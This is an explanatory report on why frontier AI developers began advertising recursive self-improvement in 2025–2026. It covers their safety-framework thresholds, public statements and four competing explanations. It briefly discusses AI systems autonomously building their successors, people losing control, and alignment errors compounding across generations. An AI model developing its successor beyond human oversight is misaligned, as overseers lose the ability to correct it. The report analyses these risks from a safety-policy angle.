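# Why frontier AI developers began publicly advertising recursive self-improvement

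## What recursive self-improvement means and what it is to advertise it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same for their successors. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists discussed it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. From 2025, several frontier developers said publicly that they were pursuing RSI, getting close to it or seeing its first signs. Observers disagree about why. Some take the companies at their word, while others point to the money, staff and political goodwill that such statements can bring, or dismiss the claims as hype.

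Two kinds of AI system appear in nearly all of these statements. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem at length before answering. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. Writing code and running experiments are two of the main things AI researchers do, so a system that can do both takes over part of its makers' job.

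### Good's argument

The argument behind RSI comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

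Good left the repetition implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, describes it explicitly. One system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each should be better at AI research than its maker. This loop is RSI, a name the study credits to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) compared 28 publications and found that most of the field's terms never caught on beyond the work that introduced them, though "recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that did.

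RSI does not have to produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kAʳ, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the time each round of improvement takes, which this equation leaves out. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. RSI might also only multiply the existing pace of progress. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. A company can therefore claim RSI without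 claiming an intelligence explosion, though its audience may well think it is claiming both.

### Four claims under one name

A developer that talks about RSI may be making any of four claims, which differ in how much of the work people still do.

The most modest claim is that AI assists human researchers, speeding up work they still do themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this claim in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, and he called the use of existing tools to create better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

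Delegation goes further, because AI carries out research tasks that people set. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still chose the priorities, judged the results, and often intervened during the work. Of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

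A developer may instead claim that AI runs research projects from the first hypothesis to the last experiment. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a team of AI agents working on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic conceded that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

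Full RSI is the end point, where an AI system designs and builds its successor without human researchers. Anthropic used the term RSI only for this stage, defining it as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added, "We are not there yet." OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As OpenAI described it, that system would work under human supervision, so it would fall short of full RSI.

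In practice, the borders between these claims are less clear. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, grades the autonomy of AI in research on a five-level scale, whose top two levels differ in whether the AI chooses its own research objectives. The model's builders graded their own work between level two and level four depending on the task, with more room for autonomy in operations than in design. One company can therefore be at several levels at once. The scale also measures only autonomy, not how much time AI saves. AI could make a laboratory's programmers four times faster without taking over any decisions, or run a project alone without saving anyone time.

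Specialists disagree about how broadly to apply the term. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where "humans are still doing almost all of the work". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise counts weak, non-autonomous loops as a form of recursive improvement and says they are arguably already running. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has used the term both ways within a month. He co-wrote the essay that confines it to full RSI, and in a newsletter that Cunningham quotes, he set this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Two people can therefore agree on the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI has begun there.

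There is also a factual disagreement over whether success with the modest claims is evidence for the ambitious one. Anthropic sees a continuous trend. It argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that agents are now good at this work. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI before leaving for OpenAI, was more skeptical in an interview with the German magazine *Der Spiegel* (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Yang argued that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the AI cannot yet reliably judge whether its own result is any good. Without that judgment, the loop may stop after one turn. Yang allowed that faster programming is real progress for the programmer, but did not consider it genuine RSI. The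 dispute is about the work that still falls to humans. If choosing problems and judging answers are skills that models will pick up in time, assistance leads to full RSI. But if research mostly consists of those two things, a company could automate nearly all of its coding and be hardly any closer to RSI.

### How a modest claim turns into an ambitious one

Altman's essay shows how easily an audience can mistake AI assistance for full RSI. He opened with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025) explained in *Past the event horizon?* that AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Well into the essay, Altman described a more modest process, in which people use AI tools to build better AI, and conceded that this was not the same as a system "completely autonomously updating its own code".

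Altman's concession reached fewer readers than his opening line. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* attributed to him the claim that AI "is already rewriting its own code", and the first sentence added that it was doing so "independently". His denial appears further down the same article. The journalist made the mistake, but Altman chose his own opening line, and anyone who read only first lines that week came away believing that full RSI was under way.

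Both articles added to the confusion by also describing a real experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Tokyo startup Sakana AI and the computer scientist Jeff Clune had presented a few weeks earlier. This program does rewrite its own code, and over 80 generations it raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, from 20% to 50%. But the code it rewrites is the software around a language model, which controls things like the tools the model can use. The gains persisted when the researchers swapped in a different model. So "AI rewrites its own code" was literally true of this system in June 2025, but the system had not built a better model.

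A year later, a statistic received similar coverage. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in which "its own" reads most naturally as Claude's. But a company's codebase contains much besides the code for making a model, and programmers do not write a model line by line. AI is "grown more than designed", as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind*. It results from repeating a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power. The share of the code that Claude writes is therefore a poor guide to how much of the work of making its successor it does.

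### Advertising RSI

A company advertises RSI when it tells people outside the company, such as investors, potential recruits, officials or the general public, that it is pursuing, approaching or achieving RSI. The tone may be promising or warning. Accurate and honest statements count as advertising too, so the word does not imply bad faith.

A developer can advertise RSI in several ways, and outsiders would have to check each differently. It can adopt RSI as a goal, a commitment they can check against its budget and hiring. It can forecast RSI, in which case they have to wait to see whether it happens. It can report progress, which they could verify at once if they had the company's data. Or it can warn of what RSI might do, usually in conditional terms that no later event would clearly refute.

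Pachocki did three of these things in one essay, setting out a goal ("we focus OpenAI research towards RSI"), a forecast (a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could carry on into RSI) and a warning (the moment "calls for extreme caution"). OpenAI published its progress report on the same day, 6 September 2026, and said in it that the benefits of automated research did not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". The two texts are slightly at odds. Pachocki tried to reconcile them by arguing that OpenAI must head towards RSI to remain at the frontier, even if a great acceleration would be the wrong choice for researchers collectively.

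A developer that warns of RSI also promotes its product, because it is telling people that its models may soon do the work of its own highly paid researchers. A drug company that warns of liver damage is disclosing a defect, whereas the danger of RSI arises because the product works. The warning is credible only if the capability is near, so anyone who accepts the warning also accepts the sales claim. Good had already linked the promise and the danger in 1965, when he argued that machines would leave human intelligence far behind and that human survival depended on building one early.

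*When AI builds itself* is the clearest case. In it, Anthropic combined productivity figures, a forecast and an account of how people might lose control of AI, and supported creating the option of a verified, industry-wide pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. The timing suggests a commercial motive but doesn't establish one, because a company that truly feared RSI would also have had reason to speak in June 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay, according to a comment reprinted in *RSI Is the New AGI*.

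Arguments about such statements tend to run three questions together:

- Does the speaker believe the claim?
- Does the evidence support it?
- Why say it in public?

The critics who, by Kahn's account, accused Altman of "shameless hype" were answering all of these questions at once, but each can have a different answer. Altman may have believed everything he claimed. His evidence was still thin, because it consisted of scientists' own estimates of their productivity, and Anthropic itself cautions that people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Even a sincere and well-founded belief would not explain why a company published it, since companies keep many such beliefs to themselves. OpenAI said it released its figures to inform the public and to encourage other developers to disclose theirs. It could have fully meant this and still welcomed what the attention did for its business.

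## What developers said in public, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers wrote about automated AI research well before 2025, mostly in safety documents that treated it as something a future model might do and a company should prepare for. In 2025, chief executives began describing it as something their own companies were already doing or would do by a set date.

### A safety tool and a danger, 2023 to early 2025

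OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, set out a plan for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that would work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI would first align this system, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable ones. It gave the project four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

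Much of what developers said later is already in this announcement. OpenAI set a target and a deadline, warned that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could lead to human extinction, and appealed for recruits: "We need the world's best minds to solve this problem." But it was addressing machine-learning researchers who might join, and it wanted the automated researcher for safety work. It did not present automation as a way to make more capable models, and it wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now", though it might arrive within the decade.

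In autumn 2023, developers began publishing safety frameworks, documents in which a company lists the capabilities it would consider dangerous and the precautions it would take. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve developers with one by 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all listed automated AI research among the dangerous capabilities, for somewhat different reasons.

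Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) graded models by safety level, loosely imitating the biosafety levels laboratories use for pathogens. "Autonomous AI research" was one of Anthropic's early guesses at what would put a model on the fourth level. Anthropic worried that such a model, if stolen, would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program".

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* classified a model as a "critical" risk if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI worried that "it could set off an intelligence explosion". The company ruled out further development of any model that still posed a critical risk after safeguards.

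Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It would reach the higher one if it could cheaply automate the whole research process, "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". Growth is hyperbolic when r is greater than 1 in the equation given earlier.

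Over the next year the thresholds became more concrete. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, or that could greatly speed up AI progress. Anthropic then split this into two thresholds and specified the safeguards for each. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly strong security for models that could speed up or automate AI development, because their uncontrolled spread would be very hard to manage.

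OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 made AI self-improvement one of the three categories of risk that the company tracked most closely, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It classed a model as critical in this category if the model was "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". A model would meet this definition if it was an AI agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. In either case, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

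OpenAI wrote about an intelligence explosion eighteen months before Altman's essay, in a policy document that few customers would read. Officials and safety specialists did read such documents, and a company might have wanted to impress them. But its statements about future models were conditional, and no developer was yet telling the public that the process had begun.

### First claims about their own systems, 2025

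In June 2025, two months after OpenAI published its revised framework, its chief executive, Sam Altman, applied the phrase "larval version of recursive self-improvement" to ordinary working practice. That practice was nowhere near recursive self-improvement by the framework's tests, and OpenAI had reserved the term for a danger so serious that it would stop work. Altman was writing for general readers on his personal blog, and his tone also differed from the framework's. He wrote that "perhaps nothing is quite as significant" about advanced AI as the fact that it can speed up AI research, and he left the "serious challenges" until near the end.

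Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, followed on 30 July with an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that over the last few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said superintelligence was "now in sight". He named no system and gave no measurement, so outsiders cannot check the claim. His words could describe anything from a coding agent that helps Meta's engineers to a model that redesigns itself. Most of the letter is about what Meta would offer people, including glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, and two sentences discuss the risks. Windows Central reported that the letter came out hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, so investors were an obvious part of the audience.

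Not everyone at Meta shared this enthusiasm. In December, two researchers at FAIR, one of its AI laboratories, called self-improvement a goal "fraught with danger" that might take time to achieve in full. Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), argued for building AI that is good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiments, which they thought would be safer and more achievable. Zuckerberg's letter is therefore better evidence of what Meta's chief executive wanted the public to hear than of what its researchers believed.

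OpenAI was the first of these companies to set dates for automating AI research. On 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki gave a public presentation on the company's reorganisation, infrastructure plans and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the goals they presented as OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research. The company aimed to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028.

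In 2023, OpenAI promised an automated alignment researcher. Its later plan was for a system that would do AI research in general, including research that makes models more capable. The plan's first target, an AI research intern, resembled a capability Anthropic had listed as a reason for extra precautions, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. The match is loose, because OpenAI's intern would work under human direction and Anthropic's threshold required full automation.

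Setting these targets did not break OpenAI's own rules either. The April framework required the company to stop and specify safeguards at the critical level, which an automated researcher of ordinary ability might never reach. Still, OpenAI had now publicly set a date for getting close to that level.

The description of the 2028 target has also changed. The Decoder called the system "fully autonomous", but in September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". The Decoder was paraphrasing, so "fully autonomous" may be the journalist's phrase. A system could also run a project by itself and still have a supervisor. Still, the two descriptions would give readers quite different ideas of how much control people would keep.

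### Forecasts and progress reports, 2026

Anthropic's Jack Clark, who writes an AI research newsletter, made the boldest forecast. On 4 May 2026, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at "60%+". He meant full recursive self-improvement, which he defined at the end of the essay as when "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". There he put the chance at about 60%, and at 30% for 2027. He thought AI could already automate most of the engineering but had not yet shown the creativity that some research seems to need.

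Clark's forecast is much easier to check than Zuckerberg's remark about glimpses, because it has a date and a number, and Clark said he had drawn mainly on public information. He also said that if he was wrong, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. He seemed alarmed by his own forecast and worried, among other things, that small errors in alignment could build up over generations of self-improvement. If a method is 99.9% accurate and each generation inherits the last one's errors, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

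Clark based his forecast partly on the companies' own announcements, citing OpenAI's research intern, Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers and several start-ups. He reasoned that so much money directed at one goal should produce at least some progress. His reasoning is sensible, but relying on these announcements means the statements in this record are not independent of one another. The target OpenAI announced in October 2025 helped support the forecast that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made seven months later. He judged Google DeepMind the "most circumspect of the big three" and quoted only its view that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible".

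A month later, on 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro. Anthropic intended it for policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and invited them to discuss what should happen next. The post reached many more people, and by the next day Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, had called it viral.

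Anthropic's essay is more guarded than Clark's newsletter. It gives no probability or date for full RSI. Anthropic warned only that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The essay describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, which Anthropic thought unlikely. In another, AI does much of the work of AI development while people still set the direction. Anthropic thought the world was probably heading there. The third is full RSI, which Anthropic called plausible but "not inevitable".

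The two texts do not contradict each other, since a short period of human direction could come first. But Anthropic left out a far more exciting number that one of the essay's authors had just published. This is only weak evidence against the simplest hype explanation, that the company wanted only to excite people, because lawyers would also advise caution to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

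On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published two posts that made recursive self-improvement (RSI) central to how it described itself. One was an essay by Pachocki for general readers, and the other was a progress report for readers who already knew the field. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the report that day, noted that it never spells out the abbreviation, and suggested that RSI was becoming OpenAI's "new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the older name for the industry's ultimate goal.

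OpenAI wrote of its "progress toward RSI" and used "full RSI" for the end point. It said it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". A company can make progress toward something for years without reaching it, so this wording let OpenAI report on RSI without having to say whether RSI had begun.

The date of these posts is easy to explain, because OpenAI had named September 2026 eleven months earlier and silence would have looked like failure. It was also not an obvious moment for publicity, since both texts appeared over the Labor Day weekend, a US public holiday (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

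### What needs explaining

The statements from the middle of 2025 are the hardest to explain. Within five months, Altman, Zuckerberg and then OpenAI as a company made public claims of a kind rarely seen before. Later statements are easier to explain because each one made the next more likely. When a developer publishes a target, it sets itself a deadline and gives its rivals a reason to comment.

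The companies also talked about RSI in quite different ways. Meta made a promise with hardly any warning. OpenAI set dates. Anthropic reported that it was handing a growing share of AI development to its models, but it announced no date for full RSI and presented it mainly as something to prepare for. All of these companies had better coding agents and needed money, so neither factor can by itself explain why Zuckerberg and Clark sounded so different. The explanation also has to include differences between the companies, such as what they sell or whom they hope to persuade.

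Developers also made a habit of announcing a goal and warning against it in the same document. The clearest example is Pachocki's essay, which sets out a research goal and calls for extreme caution. OpenAI had already combined the two in 2023, when it warned of extinction and presented an automated researcher as the remedy. It repeated the argument in the progress report, noting that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". By 2026, however, safety was one of several uses for the system. Developers did not invent the warnings in 2025 to support a sales campaign, though a company can use a sincere, long-held worry for new purposes.

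### Did belief change, or only the willingness to speak?

Senior people at these companies had taken recursive self-improvement seriously for years, so the idea was not new to them in 2025. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the 2023 alignment project with Jan Leike. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were among the leaders who oversaw the framework that mentioned hyperbolic growth.

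Developers may well have come to think recursive self-improvement was closer. In 2023, Anthropic considered it too early to define its fourth safety level with any confidence. In May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to have its framework working by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". By April 2025, OpenAI saw itself as "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". Clark wrote that he had come to his view "reluctantly", and that the subject had for decades seemed like "a science fiction ghost story".

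Pachocki's recollections partly suggest the opposite. He wrote that in mid-2023, early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime", and that he and a colleague spent that night at the office "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". If he remembers correctly, he was privately convinced three years before the essay. But he published this memory in 2026, when it suited his argument, and his conviction was about very capable machines in general rather than RSI. He based his expectation of RSI on internal results and said that OpenAI's understanding had changed since 2023.

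Developers also became more willing to speak about RSI, and this depended a good deal on how they defined it. Altman could announce a larval form of RSI without changing his beliefs about OpenAI's laboratory, by counting people working with AI tools, which OpenAI's framework had not done two months earlier.

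## Four explanations and what each predicts

Observers have offered four explanations for the change that began in 2025: belief, competition, government favour and hype. People often state these too loosely to test, but each can be restated as a causal claim that evidence could disprove.

### The four claims

According to the belief explanation, leaders said automated AI research was near because technical progress, mainly in reasoning models and coding agents, had convinced them it was. This explanation is false if they privately expected it much later than they told the public, or if they would have said the same things whatever their models could do.

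The second condition matters because sincere belief can have other sources. People in the field told the newsletter *The Attack Surface* that AI companies take RSI more seriously than universities do, partly because believers are more likely to join the companies. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that company leaders gave the same warnings about AI before they had companies to promote. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but a conviction that old cannot explain why the statements changed in 2025.

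The competition explanation is that a company advertises RSI because the message attracts investors and researchers. It is false if neither group responds, or if the company would say the same with no money to raise or jobs to fill. Warnings are compatible with this explanation if they don't scare investors away, and Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported that the prospect of an AI apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish", meaning that it encouraged investors. If so, a company competing for money has little reason to avoid alarming statements.

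The government explanation is that a company advertises RSI to win contracts, light rules or protection from rivals. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, calling it a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to get the state to write rules that suit the company. But the three favours call for different messages. A company that wants contracts should sound capable and dependable. One that wants light rules should make the danger sound manageable, and one that wants protection should make it sound so great that only a few firms can be trusted with the technology. Unless the explanation specifies which favour the company wants, almost any statement can count as support. Once the favour is specified, the explanation is false if the company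 keeps repeating a message that is losing it that favour.

The hype explanation is that companies inflate their claims beyond the evidence because attention benefits them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, treats even warnings of extinction as a sales pitch. The explanation is false if outsiders with full access to a company's data would find its claims justified, or if the company overestimated its progress by honest mistake.

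### Why more than one can be true

A founder could sincerely expect full RSI by 2028, announce that forecast a week before a funding round to impress investors, and overstate the evidence for it. Belief, competition and hype would all correctly explain the announcement. Belief concerns what the founder thinks, competition and government favour concern why the company published the forecast, and hype concerns whether the evidence supports it. Calling the announcement hype also implies a wish for attention, money or backing, but not which of these was wanted or whether the founder believed the forecast.

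Belief can even produce the financial motive. *If the superintelligence were near fallacy*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that a company hoping to be the first to build superintelligence must expect its training costs to grow exponentially, and that its revenue won't cover them if a rival is willing to run larger losses with investors' money. A believer therefore has more reason to court investors than a skeptic. The essay also rejects a common argument against sincerity, that nobody who expected superintelligence soon would bother putting advertisements in a chatbot, because advertisements bring in revenue, which investors understand, and protect the company if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The defence is fair, but it makes belief harder to test, since almost any commercial decision is then compatible with believing.

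Some observers combine the explanations. *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* noted that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but still judged that Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere". The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the companies' forecasts in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. However, conversations with people connected to the companies convinced Newport that a sincere "commitment to futurist ideas" drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

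It makes more sense to ask how much each cause contributed, and whether the company would have said the same thing, as loudly and at the same time, without it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* used a similar test in 2024 to examine whether talk of extinction served the technology industry, by checking whether the heads of its largest firms were among the most eager to spread it. Elon Musk was the only current leader of such a firm to say explicitly that AI could threaten human existence, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly played down the danger.

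The test counts against a conspiracy of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence against the competition explanation, because Microsoft and Nvidia had large profits and much less need to impress investors than OpenAI or Anthropic. The test also covers only warnings, and Zuckerberg, one of the leaders who had dismissed the danger, advertised RSI in 2025.

### Whose motive?

Many people can shape a company's statement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had two authors, an editor, three people who made the graphics, two who collected data for the graphics and 17 who gave feedback. Anthropic added that the employees it quoted were expressing individual views, "not official company positions". Such a document can reflect at least three motives. A leader may want to warn the world. A communications team may choose the date and the most quotable figure to get coverage. The company's policy, meaning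 what it commits its money and staff to, may follow neither of these aims.

A company document can give a more cautious figure than the company's leaders do. Anthropic's leaders had said publicly that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, a figure that included scripts and experimental code. The essay's figure of more than 80% counted only code merged into production.

Critics sometimes use evidence about one of these motives to judge another. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the essay was not "a genuine call to slow down", because blog posts by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that he wanted to keep going at full speed. Amodei's wishes are good evidence of what Anthropic will do, but they reveal little about whether Clark and Favaro, who wrote the essay, meant what they wrote. Anthropic's staff also feel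 the tension between warning about AI and building it. Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's work on the effects of AI on society, said that "we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths", in a remark reprinted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

### What outsiders should expect to see

The table lists seven things that outsiders can at least partly observe. Each column covers one explanation and shows what to expect if it is the main one. Cells marked "Shared" have the same prediction as another cell in their row, so evidence on that row cannot decide between those explanations.

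| What to observe | Belief | Competition | Government | Hype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private against public statements | Leaders are as bold in private as in public | Leaders are boldest with investors and recruits | Leaders are boldest with officials | Leaders are more modest in private, unless they believe their own exaggeration |
| Statements under legal liability | Shared: the claims remain, with caveats | Shared: the claims remain, with caveats | No clear prediction | The claims shrink or disappear |
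| Spending and staffing | Shared: money and staff move into automating research | Shared: money and staff move into automating research | Lobbying and government sales teams grow | Budgets hardly change |
| Timing against fundraising | Statements follow technical results | Shared: statements cluster around funding rounds and share sales | Statements cluster around bills and contract decisions | Shared: statements cluster around funding rounds and share sales |
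| Disclosure of unfavourable data | Shared: the company publishes some | Shared: the company holds it back | Shared: the company publishes some | Shared: the company holds it back |
| Response to a missed target | The company admits the miss and revises its forecast | Shared: the company loosens the target and declares success | The company blames regulation or asks for state help | Shared: the company loosens the target and declares success |
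| Willingness to accept costly limits | Shared: the company accepts limits that also bind its rivals | Shared: the company accepts limits that also bind its rivals | The company backs limits that weigh more on its rivals | The company accepts only limits that cost it little |

An observation helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose sincere companies would admit a missed target 60% of the time, and companies interested only in attention would do so 20% of the time. An admission would then triple the odds that a company is sincere rather than interested only in attention.

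In the table, the belief explanation shares three predictions with competition and none with hype. Evidence against hype is therefore often still consistent with competition. A company that spends billions on automating research is probably not bluffing, but it might spend that much because investors gave it the money for that purpose.

Timing, the evidence critics cite most, is weaker than it looks. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's essay came out days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. In November, *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) again linked the company's stock market debut with the debate over how fast AI was advancing. But if a company is always raising money, anything it publishes will come out near a funding event. Good technical results also lead to both announcements and investment, so the two would coincide even if nobody had planned it. Timing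 would be better evidence if a company stopped making these announcements whenever it had enough money.

Publishing unfavourable data also fits more than one explanation. Anthropic reported that its models chose a better next step than its researchers in 64% of a set of cases where the researcher had taken a detour. It added in a footnote that the models did better only about 20% of the time where the researcher's choice had been strong. A company would include that footnote if it were sincere, or if it wanted officials to trust it.

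Whether a company publishes favourable data can help distinguish competition from hype. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR, which wrote a report on Anthropic's research acceleration, said Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help other companies. A company that wanted only attention would have shown its best evidence, while one guarding its lead would hide it. However, outsiders cannot check whether the redacted evidence is as good as METR judged.

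The last row depends on who else accepts the limit. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and warned that whoever carried on alone "could inherit the lead". Either fear of RSI or a wish to protect market share could explain that statement. Merely calling for coordination is cheap talk because it "costs nothing", as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* observed. Accepting an expensive limit alone would be a costly signal, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell how much a developer has given up. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, its other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

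### If a company missed its date

A developer could promise an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the date OpenAI has chosen. When that date arrives, its best system might run experiments well but abandon most projects unless a person steps in.

Outsiders might not learn that the company had missed its goal. When OpenAI announced that it had achieved its earlier goal of a research intern, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements, judged the result and announced it. A developer in that position can call a system that often needs people to rescue it an automated researcher "under human supervision". To detect a loosened definition, outsiders would need one that the company had published before the deadline, with a test that someone else could run.

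Even a clear miss would not show that the promise was insincere. Clark put the chance of full RSI by the end of 2028 at 60%, and someone who sincerely gives those odds should expect to be wrong four times in ten. Three independent forecasts at 60% would all fail only about 6% of the time, so three misses would cast doubt on the forecaster's judgment or honesty.

The company's response to a missed date would be better evidence. Admitting the miss, explaining what it had misjudged and moving the date back would support the belief explanation, and the more the admission hurt the company, the stronger that support would be. When OpenAI announced its dates in October 2025, Altman said, "We may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). That disclaimer would make an admission less embarrassing,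 but an admission just before a share sale would still be expensive.

The competition and hype explanations both predict that the company would loosen the definition and declare success, so outsiders would need other evidence to tell them apart. If the company called the project a failure in internal memos and left the claim of success out of its next legal filing, that would point to deliberate exaggeration. If it called the project a success in the memos and repeated the claim in the filing, its leaders probably believed it, however generous their definition. Continued heavy spending on automated research would weaken the case for hype but would not distinguish belief from competition.

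The company might instead blame electricity shortages or regulation and ask the government for help, as the government explanation predicts. But the shortages could be real, so outsiders would have to check whether rivals facing the same shortages had met their own targets.

The hardest response to judge would be that the system works but is too dangerous to use, because both a sincere company and one with nothing to show might well say this. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the company let independent testers examine the system.

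## Belief based on reasoning models and coding agents

People at frontier developers who expect automated AI research soon mostly argue from the way models learn. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. Reinforcement learning reliably makes a model better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics.
2. AI research consists largely of such tasks.
3. Coding agents can complete longer and longer tasks, and the trend is steady.
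4. Therefore AI will soon be able to do most AI research.

No developer has published the argument in exactly this form, but Clark's forecast and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both rely on most of it. Critics also accept much of it, but they mainly doubt that AI research consists of checkable tasks and that finishing those tasks faster would make AI improve much faster.

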